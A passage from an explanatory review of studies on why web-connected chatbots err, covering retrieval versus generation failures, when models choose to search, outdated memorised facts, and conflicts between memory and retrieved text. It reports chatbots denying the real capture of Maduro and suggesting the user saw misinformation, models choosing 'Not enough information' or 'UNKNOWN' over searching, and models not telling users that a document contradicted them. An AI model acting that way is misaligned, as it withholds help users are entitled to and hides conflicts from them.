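When DeVerna and colleagues also gave the search version of GPT-4o six summaries, it linked to the exact article in 59% of its answers. The summary format had no place for a link. The summaries may have helped the model write better queries, or made it more likely to cite a page it had already found. Either way, the article was available for at least some of the claims where the model had previously not cited it.

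Gemini never linked to the exact article. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link of any kind in only 14 of about 6,100 answers, so it may have rarely searched, or searched but not cited what it found. The researchers think it had difficulty retrieving useful sources, but the links alone aren't enough to confirm that.

The curated summaries also had the advantage of ending with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the right summary was among the six supplied, so the model only had to recognise it and copy the rating. The experiment shows that models can use a correct answer when they receive one, but it hardly tests whether they can weigh evidence and reach a verdict themselves.

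The six-point scale may also understate how useful web search is. A model that finds good evidence and calls a claim "False" gets no credit if PolitiFact called it "Mostly False", even though its answer would help someone who only wanted to know whether to believe the claim.

### Why studies divide the blame differently

Suzgun and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the BBC errors to retrieval, but *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no single dominant cause of failure in a common type of search agent. That agent was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Both results can be right, because the systems and questions were very different. The BBC questions mostly asked for a single detail. Having to combine several facts gives a model more chances to make a mistake after it finds the right text.

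The design of the search system can also change what share of errors comes from retrieval rather than generation. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that lists the facts a question requires, checks which are missing from the retrieved text, and searches again for those. On HotpotQA, allowing three rounds instead of one raised the system's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 0.398 to 0.447. Searching again for missing facts should reduce retrieval failures, so generation would cause a larger share of the remaining errors.

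Even within one system, the credit that each part gets can depend on the order in which a researcher improves them. Suppose that a chatbot has these invented accuracies:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak retriever | 40% | 65% |
| Strong retriever | 60% | 90% |

Improving both the retriever and the model adds 50 points. Improving the retriever first adds 20 points, and improving the model then adds 30. In the reverse order, each adds 25. The retriever's share of the total gain is therefore 40% or 50%, depending on the order.

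The two parts reinforce each other in this example, since a strong model gains more from good pages. But they can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In BrowseComp-Plus, moving from GPT-4.1 with keyword search to GPT-5 with dense retrieval added 55.5 points. The better retriever adds 20.8 of those points (38%) if it is introduced before the better model, but only 14.2 (26%) if it is introduced after. GPT-5 probably gained less from the better retriever because it had already compensated for poor search results by searching more.

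Averaging over both orders is one way to get a single figure. The retriever's share of the credit is then 45% in the invented example and about 32% in the real one. The average divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect on a particular product. A company with a strong model needs to know how much a better retriever would add to that model.

The results also depend on the size of each change. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 isn't comparable in cost or difficulty to replacing a keyword formula with a dense retriever. With a smaller model upgrade, retrieval would have accounted for more of the improvement.

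### Diagnosing a single wrong answer

For one wrong answer, an investigator can ask whether the retrieved context contained sufficient evidence and whether the answer followed that context.

| | Answer follows a retrieved page | Answer follows no retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | Generation error: the model relied on the wrong page | Generation error: the model misread the evidence or answered from memory |
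| Insufficient evidence | Retrieval error: the model accurately repeated an unsuitable page | Retrieval error, followed by a guess |

GPT-5's answer that Indians make up 10% of the world's merchant mariners probably belongs at the bottom left, because it matched an English page the chatbot had found. Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge belongs at the bottom right, because the model worked out a time instead of finding one. An answer that repeats an outdated page belongs on the left, in the top row if the model also had a current page and in the bottom row otherwise.

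Jiao and colleagues use a similar rule but divide the bottom row further by examining the query. They attribute the failure to the retriever if the query was specific and used the right names, and to the reasoning that produced the query if it was vague or relied on an unsupported assumption. When a failed attempt contains several errors, they classify it by the earliest one. They also separate answers that are correct but in the wrong format, like some of those in the BBC test.

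Classifying a wrong answer by its earliest error can hide a second error. If a search misses the right page, the investigator records a retrieval error, even if the model would have misread the page. Improving the search would then change the recorded error without correcting the answer.

Jiao and colleagues tested their diagnoses by using them to repair failed answers. Their system might, for example, rewrite a query or redo the reasoning with the same evidence. In tests with two small models and three search methods, it repaired 12% to 23% of the failures, while rerunning the original system repaired 7% to 17%. The targeted repairs did better in all six combinations, which suggests that the diagnoses were useful, but most of the failed answers stayed wrong.

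Because so many failures disappeared when the question was rerun unchanged, a single correct answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. A better check is to run the question several times with the original search results and several times with the missing page added. If the model is usually wrong without the page and usually right with it, the page's absence was a cause of the error. If the model is usually wrong with or without the page, finding it would not have been enough.

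## Experiments on whether the model decides to search

A better search engine can't help when a chatbot answers from memory. Some products follow a fixed rule, such as searching for every question or whenever the user presses a search button. Others use a classifier, a separate program that sorts questions before they reach the model and decides how to handle them. Many let the model decide whether to search, and its decision depends on its training and on the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before the conversation.

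Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected conversations donated by 613 users. ChatGPT and Grok searched in about 6% of exchanges, DeepSeek in 5% and Claude in 3%. The rates rose over time, so they are probably higher now.

The researchers then sent 1,000 opening prompts from ChatGPT users to four models through their APIs. ChatGPT had originally searched the web on half of these prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

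To see how much the instructions matter, researchers gave OpenAI models the search instructions from other OpenAI models' system prompts, which people had extracted and posted online. The older o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own and 169 under o4-mini's. Swapping the instructions closed 32% of the gap between the two models when o4-mini received the other's instructions and 6% when GPT-5.3-chat did, so most of the gap came from the models themselves.

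Searching more often didn't reliably produce better answers. On prompts where each model chose to search, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Another language model gave these scores, and it came within a point of human raters only 67% of the time, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that search made its answers worse.

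### Why confidence is a poor guide

A model that searches only when it is unsure will miss many facts that have changed since its training. If thousands of training pages name the same chief executive, the model will be confident of the name. That confidence was justified at the training cutoff, but the model's parameters contain no information about a successor appointed later.

Suppose a model has a probability c of knowing who held a post at its cutoff, and such posts change hands at a rate of ρ per year. After t years, the probability that the remembered name is still correct is about

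c · e^(−ρt)

If c is 98% and posts change hands once every four years on average, the probability after two years is 59%. A model that doesn't account for the elapsed time will still be 98% confident. To account for it, the model needs both today's date and its own training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models can give a cutoff that is too early while inventing details about events long after their training ended.

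In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reveals which of its facts are outdated. They asked six small open models about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen fact that has changed than to a randomly chosen one that hasn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and existing methods based on the model's uncertainty, consistency or apparent truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

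The models' internal activity was more informative. A simple classifier trained on it, called a probe, scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The probe can't be detecting the change itself, so it presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. One such sign is how often the post had changed holders, but a formula based only on that scored 0.71 on questions where the probe scored 0.91.

So a model may contain some evidence that a fact is likely to be out of date, even though its confidence doesn't reflect that evidence. But the researchers trained the probe on examples of facts that had changed after the cutoff, which a developer wouldn't have on the day it releases a model.

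### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It suggested that the user might have seen misinformation.

Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot were right about the capture. News organisations had already covered it, so a delay in publication doesn't explain the denials.

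*Wired* said the errors were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

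That is the most likely explanation, but CJR had no record of what ChatGPT did on 3 January. ChatGPT might have searched and found only older pages. Marcus found the problem gone a couple of hours after *Wired*'s test and assumed that OpenAI had patched it. But if ChatGPT searches only some of the times it is asked a given question, a second attempt could succeed without a patch.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data. If so, an automated filter caused the failure, rather than the main model's confidence in its memory. CJR quotes no explanation from OpenAI, only its general statement that ChatGPT chooses whether to search based on the question. CJR considers the failure a product defect because the companies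 advertise live search as the way to keep answers current.

Chatbots in the BBC study often accepted false premises, but here two chatbots rejected a true one. Without searching, a model trained in 2024 can't always tell a real but surprising event from a hoax.

### How often models search when they need to

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) used 400 multiple-choice questions to test whether models decide to search. Half were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. The other half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

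Five commercial models answered each question once with their company's search tool available and once without it. On the general-knowledge questions, all five got at least 98.5% right without the tool, so they rarely needed to search.

| Model | Searched, general knowledge | Searched, news | Correct on news, tool available | Correct on news, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% | 37% |
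| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 24% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 26% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unknown | unknown | 59% | 32% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok searched for nearly all the news questions and almost none of the others. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results, but got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "Not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. In those 90 cases, it may have detected that it lacked the information, but it still didn't run a search that could have found it.

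Mistral failed to answer 111 news questions correctly, 110 of them without searching the web. GPT-5 mini failed on 35, only 6 of them without searching, and Grok failed on 34, 9 of them without searching. Not searching was therefore Mistral's main problem but a minor one for the other two.

Some of the remaining failures came from flaws in the test. A few questions referred to "the article" without naming it, and some had a wrong answer marked as correct. Other questions were easy to guess, such as one that asked which precious metal had fallen to a certain price in New Delhi, where the price suggested gold. When the models attempted news questions without the tool, they got 69% to 79% right.

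The results for Claude and Gemini are much less reliable. The researchers' software recorded a search for every Gemini answer, whether or not one took place. Claude chose "Not enough information" after 79 of its 124 recorded searches, and in 31 of those cases its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Claude's final answers may not have used the search results, because the software limited its output to 100 tokens and extracted the answer with a second call.

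### The wording of the question and the instructions

About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without one. Grok searched for 99% and 77%, and Mistral for 34% and 2%. The models were therefore responding partly to the wording. People often leave out such cues, especially when they don't know that something has changed.

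The system prompt may also have reduced searching. When the search tool was available, the prompt told models to use it only for "current, real-time information" or obscure facts they didn't know. A model that followed this instruction literally would still have searched for most of the news questions, since few people would know the answers. But the prompt also told models to answer "based on your knowledge", which could have discouraged searching.

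By mistake, GPT-5 mini received neither instruction, but it still behaved almost exactly like Grok, which received both. The restriction didn't stop Grok from searching, and GPT-5 mini avoided unnecessary searches without it.

The restriction may have affected Mistral more. Mistral's few searches were mostly for questions with a time cue, as would be expected if it followed the word "current" but not the exception for obscure facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan didn't test any model both with and without the restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the experiment by Amani and colleagues, the largest effect of new instructions was to cut a model's searches by a quarter. If the restriction had cut Mistral's searches by the same proportion, Mistral's search rate would have been about 27% without the restriction, still far below the other models' rates.

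The test also leaves out the most dangerous kind of question, where the answer the model learned in training used to be correct but no longer is. The general-knowledge questions had stable answers, and most of the news questions were about details that weren't in the models' training data.

### What forced search would fix

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; since updated with tests from August 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions, and got every question wrong when they didn't search. Those skipped searches account for about 40% of GPT-5 mini's errors and between 18% and 28% of the other models'.

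If the models had searched every time and done as well on the skipped questions as on the rest, their accuracy would have risen by about 4 to 10 percentage points, from 61–71% to 67–78%. Kale also tried an external system that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results, which raised accuracy to 85–91%. This gain is much larger than forced search alone would explain, so most of it probably came from the different search engine, queries or presentation of the results.

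*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models described people, places and other subjects from real chat logs with no search, with compulsory search and with the choice left to the model. A version of Mistral Small never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70 out of 1, but scored 0.83 when it had to search. GPT-5.5 chose to search for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, and compulsory search raised that only to 0.86.

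GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.94 if the better of its two answers to each question, one with search and one without, had been counted. This overstates what a perfect decision about searching could achieve, because some differences between the two answers are due to chance. But it suggests that forcing the model to search improved its answers to some questions and worsened its answers to others.

Forcing GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to search improved 154 of the 350 answers that had scored low or moderately without search, but worsened 48 of the 150 that had scored high. Kale found a better ratio of improved to worsened answers on older, settled facts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search, it corrected 295 answers that it had got wrong without searching and replaced 33 correct answers with wrong ones.

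Forcing the model to search could also worsen the problem with false premises that Xie and colleagues measured. Across all the types of unanswerable questions they tested, search reduced correct abstentions by 12.8% on average.

### What forced search would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers $10 per 1,000 searches, and Kale's tests cost roughly one cent per question. In Amani and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 of the 1,000 prompts without searching, so forcing one search for each of those would have cost another $8.60. A company that answers a billion questions a day would spend $10 million daily at those prices to search once for each, though its own costs are presumably lower.

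These figures exclude the cost of processing the retrieved text and users' waiting time. Xie and colleagues found that the computing cost per correct response was more than 221 times as high for a "deep research" system, which searches and reasons at length, as for the basic set-up.

A company could reduce the cost by forcing search only for questions whose answers are likely to have changed. Elbadry and colleagues simulated checking 20% of questions. Selecting them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% when selecting those where the model's first word was least certain. The simulation assumed that every check returned the right answer, which real searches don't always do.

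A narrower rule would require the model to search before denying that a reported event took place. Such denials are probably a small share of all answers, so the rule would add few searches. It would have applied to the question about Maduro.

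## Experiments that set the model's memory against retrieved text

A chatbot can search, retrieve a correct page and still give the answer it learned in training. To study this, researchers usually ask a model a question without any documents, then ask it again with a passage that contradicts its first answer. The model may keep its first answer, adopt the passage's answer or do neither, for example by declining to answer.

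Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *MemToC*. They asked a model which actor played Colonel Potter in the television series *MASH*, and it correctly named Harry Morgan. They then asked again, telling it that a lookup tool had returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commander in the series. The model changed its answer to Stevenson.

Switching was a mistake here, but it would have been right for the question about PayPal's chief executive, where the model's memory was out of date. Counting how often a model follows the text doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, so researchers also need to know which answer is true.

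### Missed corrections and false corrections

A missed correction happens when the model starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after receiving correct text. A false correction happens when the model starts with a right answer and gives it up after receiving wrong text. Missed corrections are the harmful form of parametric override and would make a chatbot stay wrong after someone publishes the truth.

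A model that can't tell true text from false can reduce one kind of error only by increasing another. If it adopts the text's answer 80% of the time, whether or not the text is right, it misses 20% of true corrections and accepts 80% of false ones. If its developer makes it more sceptical, so that it switches only half the time, both rates become 50%. The two rates always add up to 100%, and the total falls only if the model responds to something that helps distinguish true text from false, such as how plausible the claim is or how well the model knows the subject.

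Which error matters more depends on how often the text is right. Let r be the share of conflicts in which the text is right and the memory wrong, and suppose that the memory is right in all the others. If m is the rate of missed corrections and f the rate of false ones, the share of conflicts that end in a wrong answer is

r · m + (1 − r) · f

If the text is right in 90% of conflicts, the trusting model in the example gets 26% of them wrong and the sceptical one gets 50% wrong. If the text is right only half the time, both models get 50% wrong. A chatbot that mostly retrieves good pages about recent events should therefore favour the pages over its memory, even though it will sometimes repeat an error from a bad one.

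### Early experiments

Longpre and colleagues (2021) made passages that conflicted with models' memory by replacing the name that answered the question with another of the same kind. The models of the time often gave the memorised answer anyway. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) suspected that swapping names made the passages unconvincing, so they had a language model write coherent evidence for the wrong answer. Models accepted this evidence much more readily than the passages with swapped names. But when they also received a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to favour that passage.

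ClashEval (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, altered facts such as drug doses in the retrieved text by small or large amounts. Models were more likely to adopt an altered fact if they had been unsure of their own answer, and less likely if it was far from the truth. Both tendencies are sensible, but neither helps much when a model is confident in an outdated fact and the new information is surprising.

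### What small models do with a lookup result

Varlamov and colleagues prepared 542 questions, mostly about people, dates and places. Each question had a correct tool result and a plausible wrong one. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the table gives results for the four trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong result | Followed a correct result after a wrong answer | Repeated a wrong result after a different wrong answer |
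|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

These models missed at most 7% to 14% of true corrections, but they abandoned 83% to 94% of their right answers when the tool was wrong. For each model, the two rates add up to between 90% and 105%, close to the 100% expected if the model ignored whether the tool was right. The total can exceed 100% because both rates count refusals, and answers that match neither the model's original answer nor the tool's, as failures.

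Some of the false corrections were reasonable, because a model that is guessing has good reason to rely on a lookup tool. The researchers made the models give a best guess in the first round, so some of the right answers were uncertain. When they allowed Qwen to answer "I don't know", it did so on 104 of 107 trial questions.

Two people read 120 answers that the models gave after receiving a wrong result and found no mention that the result conflicted with the model's memory.

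A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on both measures. It followed 96% of the correct results but still kept only 21% of its right answers.

The rates depend heavily on how the researchers choose the wrong answers. In an early version of the test, many of the wrong results were easy to spot. After the researchers replaced nearly all of them with more plausible ones, the five models repeated wrong results 15 to 22 percentage points more often. Over several revisions, the share of right answers that the 70B model kept fell from 84% to 21%. Rewording the prompt also changed the share of right answers that a single model kept, by 7 to 15 points across three versions of the same instructions, which is as large as most of the differences between models.

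### The same content as a tool result and as a passage

A chatbot's developer can present a search result to the model in different ways. Varlamov and colleagues compared two of them by giving five models the same value either as the output of a lookup tool or as a snippet from a document search. When the value was wrong, Qwen repeated it 35 percentage points less often when it came as a snippet, and Llama 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference.

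The snippet format didn't make Llama better at telling correct values from wrong ones, because Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often. Qwen followed correct values 25 points less often, so it became less likely to follow either kind and somewhat better at telling them apart.

Experiments with passages may understate how readily a search-connected chatbot accepts output, such as a live sports score, from a tool that looks authoritative. They may still give a fair picture of ordinary web search, which returns snippets. However, the snippets in this experiment contained only the value, without the surrounding text, outlet or date that a real snippet would have.

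### Larger and newer models

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

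On multiple-choice questions, the models usually chose the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the others did. But the models usually rejected the claims in FaithEval, an older set of conflicts, because those claims openly contradict well-known facts.

Only about a third of the responses mentioned to the user that the document conflicted with the model's memory. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict to the user. They flagged more plausible documents less often. In tests with realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

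Every model started with the right answer, so these results cover only false corrections and don't show how often the same models would reject true ones. But they suggest that resistance to correction is unlikely to be the general reason chatbots stay wrong, because a model that drops a right answer for a well-written falsehood should usually accept a well-written true correction too.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports even more switching to the retrieved text. When researchers told a model what it had "previously stated" and then showed it a contradicting document, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. When they spread the exchange over several turns, the rates fell to 84.0% for GPT-5.5, 96.0% for Gemini and 85.1% for Claude. A chatbot may therefore be less likely to accept a correction later in a conversation than at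 the start.

Instructions can reverse the pattern. When the prompt emphasised the model's own knowledge, Gemini followed the document only 11.8% of the time. The same model can appear to rely too much or too little on retrieved text depending on the prompt, so a company's hidden instructions could matter as much as the choice of model.

Evidence also suggests that models accept real corrections less readily than invented facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Marjanovic and colleagues compared stable facts with facts that change over time or that people dispute. Contradicting text persuaded models least on the changeable and disputed facts. This is surprising because training data contains several versions of such facts, which should leave a model unsure, and ClashEval suggests that unsure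 models are easier to persuade. If current models behave the same way, experiments with invented changes to stable facts would underestimate how often chatbots miss real corrections.

### How often is the tool right?

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) examines conflicts that arise naturally rather than invented ones. The researchers gave seven models questions from mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests. Each model answered each question once from memory alone and once with tools alone, and the researchers counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed.

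GPT-4o had conflicts on 14.1% of the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B on 15.5%. The rates were much higher for QwQ, a smaller reasoning model (75.4%), and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned for tool use (83.2%). The paper reports an average of 49.8% for the seven models, but the figures in its table average about 40%.

The table also shows that the more reliable source differed between models. When exactly one of GPT-4o's two answers was right, it was the tool's answer 73% of the time, compared with 14% for QwQ. QwQ's tools weren't necessarily worse, since a model can choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong input or misread its output. On these questions, GPT-4o would have done better to use the tool's answer, and a model like QwQ to use the answer it gave without the tool.

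The researchers then asked the models to settle the conflicts. For GPT-4o, they report a "tool bias" of 41.7% and a "memory bias" of 41.9%, which they define in the same way as the rates of false and missed corrections. But the published figures probably measure something else. For six of the seven models, the two biases add up exactly to the share of questions on which the memory and tool answers agreed (83.6% for GPT-4o), and there is no reason to expect that of error rates among conflicts.

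The proposed remedies had modest effects. A warning about misinformation lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate from 14.1% to 13.8%, and additional retrieved text lowered it to 11.5%. QwQ's rate fell from 75.4% to 55.7% with the additional text. A lower conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the two answers can agree on something false.

None of these questions were about the news. A model can redo a calculation to check it, but it can't find out by reasoning alone who became a company's chief executive last month.

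### Training models to choose better

Varlamov and colleagues tried to train the four models to recognise when the tool was wrong. In half of the training examples the tool was right and the model had to follow it, and in the other half the tool was wrong and the model had to give the true answer. The researchers trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped them. They counted the training as a success only if the model kept more right answers without following significantly fewer correct tool results.

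The table shows the effect of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the desired answers. The before and after figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

| Model | Right answers kept | Correct results followed | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
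| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

Gemma improved on both kinds of conflict, and Llama kept more right answers with almost no downside. Qwen only became more likely to accept the tool's output. Mistral kept far more right answers, but mainly because it rejected the tool's output more often in general.

Mistral's training reduces wrong outcomes only if the retrieved text is right in less than about 60% of its conflicts with the model's memory. If the text is right in half of them, the training lowers the share of wrong outcomes from about 52% to 44%. If the text is right in 90%, the training raises that share from about 22% to 43%. A company that tested its chatbot only on false documents would see a large improvement and might release a product that rejects true corrections.

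A second training method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model a rejected answer beside each preferred one. It succeeded with the same two models but produced smaller gains, 6 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Of the eight combinations of model and training method, only Gemma with supervised fine-tuning succeeded under all three versions of the instructions.

### Telling the model what to trust

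Adding a sentence to the prompt takes far fewer resources than training the model. Varlamov and colleagues tried three such sentences. In one, they warned the model that tool outputs "may be wrong or stale". In another, they told it to trust its own knowledge if it was confident. In the third, they told it to point out any conflict and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right.

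When instructed to trust confident knowledge, Llama kept 50.6% of its right answers, up from 9.3% with the same prompt minus that instruction. It followed 79.4% of correct results, down from 87.8%. By the formula above, the instruction helps unless the tool is right in more than about 83% of conflicts. Gemma improved on both measures, keeping 25.0% of its right answers, up from 4.8%, and following slightly more correct results.

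This instruction would be risky in a chatbot that answers questions about current events, because it would tell the model to keep outdated answers it is still confident in. The tool test didn't measure this risk, because its questions have answers that don't change over time.

Telling the models to point out conflicts made them much less useful. Llama then followed only 23.5% of correct results, and Qwen 25.1%. Many of the lost correct answers became refusals. These do less harm than false answers, but a chatbot that refuses whenever the news contradicts its memory can't tell users about much of what has changed.

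### Putting the passage into the model's parameters

Another remedy aims to make the model use a retrieved page more like its own knowledge. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested a method that trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on each retrieved passage. The system adds these adapters to the model when answering and can also include the passages in the prompt as usual.

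The researchers wrote 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. They gave the models the right passages, so the test didn't involve search.

| Qwen2.5 7B received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The question only | 15.8% |
| Adapters only | 20.3% |
| Passages in the prompt | 69.8% |
| Passages and adapters | 77.2% |

The adapters barely worked on their own because they lost most of the details. With both the adapters and the passages, the model made about a quarter fewer errors than with the passages alone. Two smaller models gained 6 to 7 points.

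The method doesn't help a model judge whether a passage is true. In a separate test on an existing set of passages with deliberately falsified facts, models with both the text and the adapters gave the false answer most often. That is the desired result if the aim is to make models follow their sources. A chatbot using the method would miss fewer corrections but accept more false ones.

It would also be awkward to use on fresh news, because the system has to train an adapter for each passage first, which adds to the delay before a new page can affect an answer. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, each adapter needs about 6.7 megabytes of storage, and 900 of them need nearly 6 gigabytes.

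### What happens inside the model

When a model repeats a wrong tool result, the right answer may still be present in its internal activity. Varlamov and colleagues examined this activity in three models just before they answered. In Llama, the model's own correct answer typically ranked first among the possible next words, even when the model went on to write the tool's answer. It typically ranked second in Gemma. In Qwen it ranked around 26,000th, so the method did not detect it.

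This suggests that some models fail at choosing between two available answers, but an engineer may not be able to change the choice easily. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers made Gemma follow the tool more often by altering selected parts of its internal activity, but they couldn't reliably bring back its own answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Some components of a model appear to promote remembered answers and others to promote answers from the text, but they can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

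In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used circuit tracing to study how retrieved evidence moves through Llama 3 8B. Circuit tracing estimates how much each piece of text contributes to the answer as the model processes it layer by layer. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones on each of three sets of questions that require facts from several passages.

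When the model answered correctly, the evidence passed through longer chains of steps and the model drew on more of the text than when it answered wrongly and relied mostly on a few words. This comparison doesn't isolate misreading, because the researchers used ordinary search results, which may have lacked the evidence needed for some of the questions the model got wrong.

To deal with that problem, Guo and colleagues next assembled 667 questions and gave the model both passages that supported the answer and passages that didn't. When the model answered correctly, its early layers did more to connect the words of the question with one another than when it answered wrongly. In the wrong answers, the question fed more directly into answer words that matched the retrieved text. The researchers conclude that the model had relied on text that resembled the question before it had properly interpreted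 the question.

In this account, the model fails by relying too much on retrieved text. This is the opposite of parametric override and resembles the errors that Hu and colleagues call distraction. Instructing such a model to rely more on its sources would not help, because it already relies on the wrong ones.

The researchers then tried to correct the problem by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others. In the early layers, they strengthened the links among the question's words by 50% and halved the influence of the retrieved text. In the later layers, they strengthened the links between the question and the answer by 50%. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

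Guo and colleagues call this a 9% improvement, which is the relative gain. The absolute gain is 5.1 points, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667, and it removes about 12% of the errors. The result supports their explanation, because changing the suspected cause changed the outcome. But they made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. They also appear to have diagnosed the problem and tested the solution on the same questions, which tends to make a solution look better than it is. Nearly four in ten answers were still wrong even though the supporting passages were there.

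### From the laboratory to live chatbots

In the BBC News test, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 8.2% of errors to models that put their own reasoning or beliefs above the evidence. That looks close to the 7% to 14% of true corrections that the small models missed in the tool test. But the two percentages measure different things:

laboratory rate = missed corrections / conflicts in which the text was right

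BBC share = overrides / all wrong answers

The BBC figure comes from 123 overrides among 1,497 wrong answers. A rate roughly comparable to the laboratory one would require dividing the 123 by the number of times a model retrieved correct text that contradicted its memory, which nobody counted. If there were 1,000 such cases among the 12,600 answers, the models overrode the evidence in 12.3% of them, compared with 2.5% if there were 5,000.

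The BBC share can also change even if the models override retrieved text as often as before. If better search halved the errors attributed to retrieval and nothing else changed, the chatbots would be more accurate, but overrides would rise from 8.2% to 12.8% of all errors.

Not every override was a missed correction, because the category includes reasoning as well as memory, and the model may sometimes have been right. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 kilometres). The standard figure is 4,096 kilometres, which supported a different answer option. A model that chose that option would have overridden the article with a more accurate length.

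Most false corrections, the more common error in the laboratory, would fall outside the override category. If a chatbot has the right answer in memory but repeats a wrong one from a web page, the judges would probably record that it used a source with different details, which counts as a retrieval error. False corrections should be rare for same-day news but could be more common for older facts.

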